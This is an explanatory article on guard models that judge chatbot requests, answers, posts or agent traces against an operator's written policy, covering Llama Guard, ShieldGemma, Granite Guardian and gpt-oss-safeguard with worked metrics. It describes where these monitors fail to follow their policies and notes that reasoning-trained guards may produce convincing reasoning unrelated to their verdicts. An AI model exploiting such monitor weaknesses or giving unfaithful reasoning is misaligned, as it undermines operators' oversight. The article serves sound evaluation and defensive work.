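# Guard models that read a written safety policy at inference time

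## What it means for a guard to read a policy

A guard model is a machine-learning model that checks content for another system and returns only a verdict. The content may be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a post on a social network. The operator's software uses the verdict to block the content, let it through or send it to a human reviewer. The operator's standard is usually written down in a policy, a document that sets out rules, definitions and exceptions in ordinary language. For years most guards worked without access to that document. Newer guards take the policy as input along with each item, and their makers intend them to judge by it.

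An operator can use a guard to check requests before an AI model processes them, or to check answers before the user gets them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guards at the AI company Anthropic that does both. The output guard updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can cut off an answer halfway. On a social platform, the guard checks what users post, and there may be no AI system to protect. Some recent guards also check agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail. The guard in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) receives the record of a whole task, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' results. In most of these positions, an upload or a reply has to wait for the guard's verdict, which is why *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of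 guards for images, reports speed as well as accuracy.

Guards return verdicts in several forms. Some return only a yes or no. Shieldstral, a small guard from the French company Mistral, returns the probability that the answer to a single question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", is yes. Ponak describes this in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, written for ROOST, a nonprofit that supplies open safety tools. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) requires guards to return the violated-rule set, the complete list of rules in the policy that the content breaks. A guard can flag a post correctly and still get this list wrong.

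### How a classifier learns a standard it never sees

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The team defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided several of them by severity. It wrote labelling instructions, which outside annotators applied to samples of text. Regular calibration sessions covered borderline cases, and internal auditors checked the labels. Violations were rare, with only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involving self-harm, so the team used the current version of the classifier to select likely violations and uncertain cases for the annotators. It then trained the model to predict the labels.

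In this process, only the human annotators read the policy. They use its definitions to label texts, and the model is trained only on the texts and labels. As OpenAI writes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy." It has to infer the standard from what the flagged examples have in common and how they differ from the rest.

That inference can produce rules that nobody wrote. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues could not fix this by editing a policy, so they added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data, including the same insults aimed at groups of people and at random objects.

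More data does not always settle what the rule is. In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) give the example of learning from two labelled posts, "Immigrants are parasites" (abusive) and "I love artists" (not abusive), and then having to judge "Artists are parasites". The two labels don't determine the answer. The written policy forbids dehumanising comparisons that target a group for a protected characteristic, and its list of those characteristics does not include profession, so the post is insulting but breaks no rule. They therefore replaced the question "Is the post abusive?" with "Does the post violate the policy?", although their system still needed people to translate the policy by hand into slots for the model to fill.

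A guard that learns from labels in this way is a fixed-taxonomy guard. It is trained on one set of harm categories, so applying a new standard requires new labels and retraining. Meta wrote in *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) that covering one new type of content usually takes several months and thousands, if not millions, of examples. But such guards are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI concedes that with tens of thousands of good labels they can still outperform a model that works directly from the policy.

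### Where the written policy enters

In the traditional process the policy enters as instructions to human labellers, and a revision reaches the guard only through their work.

Developers can instead use the policy to generate the training data. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a set of natural-language rules about permitted and restricted content, and had a language model write requests and answers covering the constitution's categories. They then trained their guards on this data. Developers can edit the constitution and quickly generate new data, but the finished guard's standard is still stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

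*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) follows the same order of work. Its developers fix a constitution before they generate any records, and that constitution also names legitimate contexts to leave alone, such as journalism and victim support. Efficiency is one reason to work this way. In *PAM* (2025), a small filter trained on such data replaces a model that would have to reason through the policy for every item.

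The operator can also put the policy in the guard's input at inference time, when the guard is judging live items and its weights no longer change. A fixed-taxonomy guard computes its verdict *v* from the content *c* alone, so *v* = *f*(*c*). A guard that takes a policy *p* computes *v* = *g*(*p*, *c*), and the operator can change *p* at will.

Feng and colleagues define a policy as an ordered list of rules, each with an identifier, and the correct verdict as the set of identifiers whose rules the recorded behaviour violates. An identifier such as "R7" has meaning only within its own policy, so the guard cannot have learned in training what R7 forbids. Suppose an agent attempts an operation and the tool returns an error. The agent has violated a policy that prohibits attempting the operation, but not one that prohibits only completing it, even though the record is identical in both cases.

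*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) treats policy-violation detection, where the model gets a set of rules, as a separate task from harmful-content detection, where it gets none and predicts directly whether a post is offensive. The two tasks have the same answer for many posts, so it is hard to tell from ordinary test scores which task a guard is performing.

Real policies are also long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. When the input includes a policy that long, the post is a few lines among many pages.

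### From GPT-4 to "policy-as-prompt"

Meta's Few-Shot Learner used an early version of this approach in 2021, with one mode that worked from policy descriptions without labelled examples. Large language models made the approach widely available. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, August 2023) described a procedure that anyone with access to the model could copy. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the guideline to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline, rewrite it and run the test again. OpenAI said this cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours. For large volumes of content, it suggested training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels, which moves the policy back into the training data.

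A month later, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) reported a larger trial in *Watch Your Language*. They gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 Reddit communities and had it judge 1,000 comments from each, half of which human moderators had removed. Understanding their results requires three measures that recur throughout the research on guards.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the guard catches. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and that a guard flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

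F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean is never above the ordinary average and falls sharply when either figure is low. On a random sample of posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured the precision of Bluesky's deployed moderation system at 1.00, its recall at 0.12 and its F1 at 0.22. Everything the system flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly nine in ten violations. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would hide these misses. The guard in the invented example gets 985 of its 1,000 verdicts right, but a guard that never flagged anything would get 980 right.

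In the median Reddit community, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 83% and a recall of about 40%, so it was usually right when it flagged a comment but missed most of what the moderators had removed. Performance varied widely between communities. Its F1 was 0.79 on r/movies, but it did worse than a coin toss on r/askscience, where moderators' decisions often depend on outside knowledge.

In r/NSFW_GIF, a community whose members share sexual images, 68% of the model's errors were false alarms, compared with 13% across all communities. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to missing context and partly to the model flagging sexual content that the community wants. The second cause looks like an early example of a safety prior, a judgement of harm that a model learns in training and applies regardless of the policy it is given.

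*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, January 2024) describes a simple method in which someone writes a policy document and gives it to the model as a prompt, together with the text to classify. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had run safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook respectively, reported that the models were brittle, lost track of longer instructions, and were too expensive and slow for live moderation. They expected a new generation of models that would specialise in interpreting policies. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025.

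*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the music service Spotify, named and formalised the practice and listed its technical and organisational challenges. In the older pipeline it describes, human annotators apply the guidelines to produce training data for a model. Policy-as-prompt puts the guidelines directly into the model's input, which avoids the need to relabel old data after each revision, a task that is often impractical. The drawback is that the prompt has to convey every nuance of the policy by itself, whereas in a large labelled data set the errors of individual annotators tend to cancel out.

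Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that changing a moderation standard by editing a sentence is appealing but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the new standard. A moderation policy given to a general-purpose model is only one of several instructions, and it ranks below those of the company that built the model, even if it is written as a hard rule. This objection applies most strongly to chat models used as moderators. Guards trained for moderation may follow their policies more closely, but that needs to be tested.

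An operator can also supply past moderation decisions at inference time for the model to generalise from. Majumdar and colleagues tested this alongside written policies. On random Bluesky posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 with the best selection of examples and 0.60 with the written policy, but using the examples cost about three times as much and took about three times as long. *Case as Judge* (2026) builds a whole system on past decisions and changes the policy by relabelling them.

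Reading a written policy at inference time has nonetheless become the usual design for guard models. Ponak reports that the vast majority of open-weight safety models (those that anyone can download and run) released in 2026 adapt to the operator's policy. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Live chat long relied on fixed classifiers because models that write out a response take seconds per check. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a family of "decision models" that read a policy and return scores for set answers without writing a response. These are fast enough for game lobby chat.

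### A policy for a game forum

OpenAI itself offers a gaming forum as an example of a site that might want its own rules on cheating. Here is an invented policy for one:

- **Rule 1.** Do not explain how to cheat in ranked matches.
- **Rule 2.** Do not sell accounts.
- **Rule 3.** A post that reports a flaw so that the developers can fix it does not break Rule 1.

And here is an invented post:

> In ranked, climb the north tower, drop your shield on the top rung and crouch. You fall inside the wall, where nobody can hit you but you can still shoot. Devs, please fix this before the weekend.

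The first two sentences of the post are working instructions for cheating, so it seems to break Rule 1. But the last sentence brings it under the exemption in Rule 3, so the correct set of violated rules is empty. Without Rule 3, the same post breaks Rule 1. It would also break Rule 1 if Rule 3 covered only reports that players send to the developers privately, because the post is public. Removing Rule 2 from the original policy should leave the set of violated rules empty.

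A guard could get some of these right without using the policy. If its training taught it that video-game glitches are harmless, it will always pass the post, which is correct under the original policy. A guard that treats any instructions for an exploit as harmful will always flag the post, which is correct once Rule 3 is removed. Ponak warns that published scores can mislead in the same way, because a model can do well when its built-in judgement happens to match the test's rules and then fail where an operator's rules differ. A single verdict on a single policy therefore can't show whether the guard applied the policy. A more informative test keeps the post the same, edits the rules, and checks whether the verdict changes as the new text requires.

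## Guards that take a list of categories: Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, takes its policy as a list of harm categories in the input. Meta trained it on edited versions of the list, so that the same content could be unsafe under one list and safe under another. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools each enforced a fixed policy, and that none treated checking a user's request and checking a chatbot's answer as separate tasks. They fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 language model, with 7 billion parameters, to do both.

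### Llama Guard's input and output

The input has four parts. The first states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's for unsafe content. The second lists the categories, each with a number, a name and a plain-language description of what is safe and unsafe. The third is the conversation. The fourth sets the output format, in which the first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must give the numbers of the violated categories.

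In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the model is checking the user's message, and "unsafe" followed by "O3", the list's code for criminal planning, when it is checking the chatbot's reply. The probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word also serves as a score, so an operator can set the threshold for blocking.

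Meta's own list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Some of the descriptions also set rules. If a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any answer that doesn't link to health resources is a violation. Criminal planning covers only content that doesn't fall under another category. Inan and colleagues wanted operators to be able to replace the list and its descriptions, and wrote that the model "should only take into account the given categories and their descriptions."

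### Training on shortened lists

Meta's in-house specialists labelled 13,997 pairs of requests and answers against the six categories, and three quarters went into training. Inan and colleagues varied the list of categories between training examples, because a model that always saw the same list could have ignored it, as a fixed-taxonomy guard does.

The game-forum policy can show how this works. Leave out Rule 3, so that the post about the tower breaks Rule 1, the ban on explaining how to cheat. One labelled example then yields several:

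| Version of the example | Rules in the input | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1: cheating; 2: account sales | unsafe, 1 |
| Unviolated rule dropped | 1: cheating | unsafe, 1 |
| Numbers shuffled | 1: account sales; 2: cheating | unsafe, 2 |
| Violated rule dropped | 1: account sales | safe |

A guard that always calls this post unsafe gets the first line of the output right in the first three versions. Shuffling means the guard must use the list to find the number, but it can still output "unsafe" without using the list. Only the last version requires the guard to use the list to choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

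Suppose a guard ignores the list and gives this post a probability *q* of being unsafe. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, so its total penalty over the original example and the version without the violated rule is −ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.5, where it equals 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. A guard that checks whether the list mentions cheating can bring the penalty close to zero, so training should push the model towards checking.

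This teaches the guard a limited kind of reading, though, because it can get all four versions right by checking whether any category name in the list matches the post's topic. No example keeps a category's name and changes its definition.

The procedure also assumes that categories are independent of each other. Write *V*(*P*, *c*) for the set of rules in policy *P* that content *c* violates. Meta's relabelling is correct if, for any shorter list *P*′,

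*V*(*P*′, *c*) = *V*(*P*, *c*) ∩ *P*′

Meta's procedure assumes that deleting rules can remove violations but never create them. Rule 3 breaks this assumption. Under the full forum policy the post violates nothing, so the procedure could delete Rule 3 as an unviolated category and keep the label "safe". But without Rule 3 the post violates Rule 1, so the guard would learn from a wrong label. Meta's own list has a similar problem. If someone deletes "violence and hate", a request for help planning an assault no longer falls under another category, so on a literal reading it counts as criminal planning, but the procedure would label it "safe".

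Inan and colleagues did not publish a comparison with a guard trained on unaltered lists, so the size of the effect is unknown. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a related measurement for a guard for AI agents that picks a policy from a library and then applies it. In training, they shuffled the order and identifiers of the policies and added decoys. Without these steps, the guard's average F1 on six benchmarks fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. However, the applicable policy always stayed in the library, so none of their alterations turned an unsafe example into a safe one.

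### Results on other taxonomies

Inan and colleagues report most results as the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall as the threshold changes. A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard that ranks content at random scores about the share of examples in the data that are violations.

Inan and colleagues' results on their own test set are good evidence that the list has some influence on Llama Guard. They put one category at a time in the input and counted violations of all other categories as acceptable. Illegal weapons accounted for only 166 of the 6,769 unsafe requests in the full data set, so a guard that ignored the list and flagged everything harmful would have a precision of about 2.5% on this category. Llama Guard had a precision of 61% and a recall of 94%. But the model was trained on this category, so the name alone may have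 been enough to make it apply a standard it had already learned.

The harder test used OpenAI's moderation data, 1,680 texts with labels for OpenAI's categories. The results were:

| Guard and input | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own six categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories (zero-shot) | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category (few-shot) | 0.872 |
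| OpenAI's own classifier | 0.856 |

A "zero-shot" input contains no worked examples, and a "few-shot" input contains a few. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests labeled for toxicity, Llama Guard scored 0.626 zero-shot, against 0.588 for OpenAI's classifier. Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting the guard through its input is effective.

Replacing Llama Guard's entire category list seems to have helped little, raising its score on OpenAI's data from 0.837 to 0.847. The score was already high with the wrong list because it measures only whether the guard can tell if a text is unsafe under any category, and the two taxonomies agree about most texts. When Inan and colleagues scored each OpenAI category separately, the results were lower, which they attribute to the mismatch between the taxonomies. Llama Guard's training, for instance, did not separate hate, hate that calls for violence,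 and violence. The examples in the few-shot version helped more than the new categories did. Retraining also worked well, since Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

### ShieldGemma: one guideline per query

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) simplified the question by checking content against one guideline at a time. Its guards have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The input contains the user's message (and the chatbot's answer, if that is being checked), a guideline such as "No Hate Speech" with a one-sentence definition, and a question about whether the content violates it. The guard's answer must start with "Yes" or "No". An operator with six guidelines runs six queries. In its tests, Google used the highest score as the overall verdict.

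The score is

*s* = [exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*] / [exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*]

LL(Yes), the log-likelihood of "Yes", is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model's first word will be "Yes". Google's tests used the settings *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, which reduce the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 going to other words, the score is 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67.

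Raising either setting pulls the score towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, the same probabilities give about 0.59. *α* has the strongest effect when both words are unlikely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.67 with *α* = 0, but 0.12/0.23 ≈ 0.52 with *α* = 0.1, which better reflects the low probability of both answers. The prompt also asks for a step-by-step explanation after the answer, but the score comes from the first word, before the model writes the explanation.

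Zeng and colleagues tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI's moderation data, using OpenAI's definitions. The 9-billion-parameter version reached an AUPRC of 0.907, above both Llama Guard and OpenAI's classifier. They did not report results on the same data with ShieldGemma's own definitions, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's definitions contributed to the score.

A comparison from IBM shows how much a guard's score can depend on the choice of guideline. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) gave ShieldGemma only the guideline on dangerous content and tested it on data covering many kinds of harm. On ToxicChat, the 9-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.18. Google had reported 0.69, using the highest of six scores and the best threshold for the data. *Granite Guardian* presents its figures as a direct comparison with IBM's guard, which was given a broad definition of harm.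 But ShieldGemma's guideline on dangerous content covers harm to oneself or others, with examples such as weapons, terrorism and suicide. A guard that followed it faithfully should let insults and sexual content through, and the benchmark would count these as misses. Some of the low score could therefore come from ShieldGemma applying its guideline correctly.

### Later versions

Later versions of Llama Guard kept the format but changed the categories. Version 3 adopted a hazard taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons and covered eight languages, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and can judge images together with text. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the same four parts as before, now with 14 categories. Operators can list only the category names or add full descriptions, which Meta invites them to edit. They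 can also leave out categories they don't need, according to Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

When the list contains only category names, the guard relies on definitions it learned in training. Meta's documents do not fully agree on those definitions. The model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, counts an answer as "specialized advice" if it gives financial, medical or legal advice or if it describes dangerous activities or objects as safe. The description in the prompt template mentions only financial, medical and legal advice. An answer that says it is safe to swim in a flooded quarry therefore violates the card's definition but not the template's. The card also omits comparisons with competing guards because they typically don't match "the specific safety policy that this classifier was trained on", meaning a policy stored in the model's weights.

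*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), from the same team at Google, applied the method to images with a 4-billion-parameter model. It kept the one-guideline query and the scoring formula. The new prompt includes an instruction to follow the specific language of the policy and add no outside interpretation. Google advertises the guard as accepting user-defined policies, but trained and tested it on the same three policies (sexual content, dangerous content and violence).

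*ShieldGemma 2* also reports a small experiment in changing a guard's policy. Google tested LlavaGuard, a rival image guard, once with LlavaGuard's own policy and prompt and once with Google's, and scored both runs against Google's labels. Google's text raised LlavaGuard's F1 from 63% to 80% for sexual content, but only from 54% to 57% for violence. With Google's definition in the input, LlavaGuard flagged every violent image, but only 40% of the images it flagged for violence were violent by Google's labels, apparently because it was still applying its own definition.

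### Granite Guardian's custom criteria

IBM's Granite Guardian uses a template similar to ShieldGemma's. The template places a definition of the risk between two markers and asks for "Yes" or "No". Padhi and colleagues designed it to accept definitions the model had not seen in training. To compute the score, they first add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes" among the 20 most likely tokens.

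IBM calls the feature "bring your own criteria". The operator writes a statement, for example that a message contains personal information, and the guard outputs "yes" if the statement is true of the text. The criterion can be any yes-or-no test, including one unrelated to harm. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) uses the feature to check compliance with written policies.

IBM Research's model card *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports tests on custom criteria, such as whether a response ends with a particular word. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the guard's accuracy on texts that meet the criterion and on texts that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. On one set of criteria, version 3.3 scored 0.458, worse than guessing. The general Granite model that version 4.1 is built on scored 0.569 with prompting alone, and version 4.1 scored 0.844. On a second set, labeled by humans, version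 3.3 scored 0.535 and version 4.1 scored 0.706. Letting the guard write out its reasoning first made it slightly less accurate on both sets.

These large gains show that training can make a guard much better at applying a criterion it is given. But whether a response ends with the word "complaint" is not a moral question, so the criterion did not compete with anything the model had learned about safety. The result does not show how well the guard would apply a policy that permits something it has learned to treat as harmful. IBM warns that custom criteria "require testing".

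### The disagreement over whether these guards read policies

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a competing guard, sorts existing guards by how well they adapt to a policy. Its table lists ShieldGemma under "pre-defined policies", Llama Guard 4 as "zero-/few-shot promptable" and Granite Guardian 3.2 as "policy-as-prompt". According to the paper, only Granite Guardian, gpt-oss-safeguard and STAND-Guard deliberately support policies as input, among the major guards it surveys. However, Meta says that operators can customise the policy in Llama Guard, and Google says the same of ShieldGemma 2.

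Both positions have some support. All of these guards accept the operator's text in their input, and IBM's template for Granite Guardian is so similar to Google's for ShieldGemma that it is hard to justify putting the two in different classes on that basis. The published scores don't obviously support the distinction either, since Granite Guardian 3.3, a later version than the one in the table, did worse than guessing on one set of custom criteria.

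ShieldGemma's training is a better reason to class it as a guard that takes a list of categories. As far as Zeng and colleagues describe it, each harm had one definition, worded slightly differently for requests and answers, so training never required the model to adjust to a changed definition. Llama Guard's training varied the list, but only by deleting and renumbering categories.

One public case shows how Llama Guard 2 can fail on an unfamiliar category. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 described a list of two categories, politics and competitors of the bank JP Morgan. When the user in a test conversation asked about savings rates at Goldman Sachs, the guard returned "safe". Someone from Meta's Llama team replied that the guard might still have limited ability to generalise to categories far from ordinary content moderation. They reported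 that the probability of "unsafe" was 0.020 with the original list and 0.148 with a longer description that named Goldman Sachs as a competitor. Adding a note to the conversation explicitly saying that it engaged with a competitor gave 0.202.

This test used one conversation and an old version of the guard. The text moved the score in the right direction, but even with a note containing the correct answer, the guard gave the message about an 80% probability of being safe. Meta's advice included lowering the threshold and fine-tuning on the new categories, but operators supply a policy hoping to avoid fine-tuning.

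More recently, Jiang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 42% for Llama Guard 4, 40% for Granite Guardian 4.1 and 20% for ShieldGemma on their benchmarks of agent behaviour, while a small general-purpose model reached 58%. They ran these three guards through the guards' standard interfaces, without the candidate policies, which they gave only to guards they classed as policy-aware. The low scores suggest that the older categories transfer badly to agents, but they are little evidence of how the guards would have performed with the right policy.

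In the original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the supplied text probably selects among concepts the model already has and adjusts them a little. That may be enough for an operator whose rules are close to the familiar harm categories.

### What a category list leaves out

A category's description can contain a short exception. ShieldGemma's definition of sexually explicit content permits medical terms and sex education, and its definition of violence excludes some material with a historical, educational or scientific context. Google also trained ShieldGemma on violence, but reported results only for its four target harms, which did not include violence.

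Exceptions written separately from the category they modify are harder to handle. ShieldGemma's method takes the highest of the separate scores as the overall score, so adding a guideline can never lower it. Suppose the forum post scores 0.90 on Rule 1 and 0.02 on Rule 2, and the operator tries to lower the overall score with a Rule 3 that exempts reports of flaws from Rule 1. Rule 3 makes no sense as a separate query, because a post cannot violate a permission, and whatever the post scores on it, the maximum stays at 0.90 or higher. The operator has to write the exception into Rule 1 and every other rule it applies to. Llama Guard receives the whole list at once and could in principle connect one entry to another, but its training treated the categories as independent.

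Some conditions depend on facts that are not in the content. A forum might allow posts about a glitch once the developers have fixed it, or apply stricter rules to new members. An operator can write such a condition into a description, but the guard can't check it without the date of the fix or the age of the account. Its output also has no option for "cannot tell".

Definitions that depart from ordinary usage create a different problem. Even common category names cover different standards. When Google relabelled images from another benchmark under its own definitions, far fewer of them counted as dangerous or violent. An operator may want to depart much further from ordinary usage. For example, the forum could define "selling an account" to include lending a friend the password for free. A guard will flag a post offering to do this only if it relies on the definition rather than the name.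 In the training that Meta and Google describe for their first versions, a category's name and definition never called for different verdicts, so the models had no chance to learn which to follow when they conflict.

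## Guards that reason over a whole policy: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a complete policy document and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The operator can put definitions, rules, exceptions and examples into one text, so the guard can connect an exception to the rule it modifies, which is impossible when each guideline arrives in a separate query. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger of the guard's two versions has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose open-weight models, and accept only text. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run and modify them, including for commercial use.

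### One post from start to finish

For each post, the operator's software sends the policy in the system message (the part of a chat model's input that holds standing instructions) and the post in the user message. A format called harmony labels the two messages, and the models do not work correctly without it.

Operators can write the policy in any form, but some layouts work better than others. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an online tutorial that draws on OpenAI's prompting guide, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples of borderline cases. The template in LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), from the maker of a program for running models on one's own computer, is similar. In this layout, the game-forum policy might become:

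- **Instructions.** Decide whether the post violates this policy. Answer only 1 (violates) or 0 (safe).
- **Definitions.** "Cheating" means using a flaw or outside software to gain an advantage in a ranked match. A "report" is a post that describes a flaw and asks the developers to fix it.
- **Violates (1).** Posts that explain how to cheat. Posts that offer an account for sale.
- **Safe (0).** Reports, even if they describe the flaw in enough detail to use it.
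- **Examples.** "Level 80 account, message me with offers" (1). "The ladder bug is ruining ranked, please patch it" (0).

Given the post about the north tower, the guard might first write that the steps for getting inside the wall explain how to cheat. It might then note that the last sentence asks the developers for a fix, compare this with the definition of a report, and conclude that the post is safe. Its final output is "0", which the operator's software acts on. Staff can read the reasoning when a verdict surprises them. However, OpenAI's technical report on the guard, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), states that the reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the supplied policy.

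Rewriting the policy has also changed it slightly. Rule 3 originally exempted reports only from Rule 1, so a post that reported a flaw and also offered an account for sale still broke Rule 2. In the new layout, such a post belongs on both lists, and there is no rule for which list takes priority. The author would have to add "unless they also offer an account for sale" to the safe list.

The instructions also set the form of the answer. The operator can ask the guard to name the broken rules. The tutorial also suggests a third option, "escalate", which sends unclear cases to a person. But unlike Llama Guard, the guard gives no probability with its label, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

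The operator can set reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort makes the guard reason more but respond more slowly. The technical report gives no classification results by effort level. It breaks down scores by effort only for a multiple-choice exam in 14 languages, which tested the models as ordinary chatbots. Going from low to high effort raised the larger model's average exam score from 78.1% to 80.9% and the smaller model's from 72.2% to 76.8%.

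The tutorial puts the best policy length at 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, though the guard can still give reasonable output with about 10,000. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, 600 tokens is about 450 words. Bluesky's policy, the shortest of the four that Majumdar and colleagues measured, is about 4,000 tokens long, and Meta's is about 35,000. Meta's would still fit in the input, since Microsoft's catalogue entry for the smaller model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, lists a limit of about 131,000 tokens. But the guard may be less accurate with such a long policy, so a large platform would probably have to condense its policy or divide it into several.

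Some published policies for the guard are much shorter. The example in Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, has a single rule, which prohibits requests for credentials or secret keys. In 2026 OpenAI published teen safety policies, written as prompts for developers to adapt, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay.

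### What the training rewarded

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a guard that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The task was to label content under a policy, and the model earned its reward by matching the correct judgements of human experts.

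OpenAI has not published the exact reward. In its simplest form, the model receives a policy *p* and content *c*, writes reasoning *z*, and gives a verdict *v*. With *y* as the expert's label, the reward is

*r* = 1 if *v* = *y*, and 0 otherwise.

The reasoning *z* does not appear in this formula, but the usual training methods raise the probability of everything the model wrote in a rewarded attempt, including *z*. A correct label therefore reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

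Suppose an expert has labelled the tower post 0, and the model makes three attempts at labelling it. In the first, it applies the exemption for reports. In the second, it ignores the policy and reasons that glitches in video games harm nobody. In the third, it misreads the exemption as covering any post that contains "please". All three attempts give 0 and get the same reward. The reward distinguishes these lines of reasoning only on items where they lead to different labels. If the training data also includes the post with the exemption deleted from the policy and an expert label of 1, the second line of reasoning fails because it still gives 0.

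How strongly this reward favours reading the policy therefore depends on the training items. If a model's own standard already gives the expert's label on 90% of them, ignoring the policy earns an average reward of 0.9, and applying it perfectly can add only 0.1. OpenAI says the model learned "to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment". That is plausible if the training policies varied enough, but the reward alone doesn't guarantee it, and OpenAI has not described how much they varied.

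OpenAI chose to put no direct training pressure on the reasoning in gpt-oss-safeguard because it considers understanding how the models reason critical to using them. It could have rewarded the reasoning as well, for instance by having another model check whether it cited the right rule. But a model rewarded for reasoning that looks right may learn to produce convincing reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the verdict.

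OpenAI's main chat models learn its safety policies through deliberative alignment. According to the tutorial, developers put the relevant rules in the system message and have a model generate answers with reasoning that refers to the rules. They then delete the rules from the input and train on what remains, so the model learns to recall them. Safety Reasoner instead receives the rules with every item. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks occur in practice.

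### The results from October 2025

OpenAI tested the guards on what it calls multi-policy accuracy. It gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. OpenAI also measured F1 on two public data sets, ToxicChat and the moderation data from its 2022 paper.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
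|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

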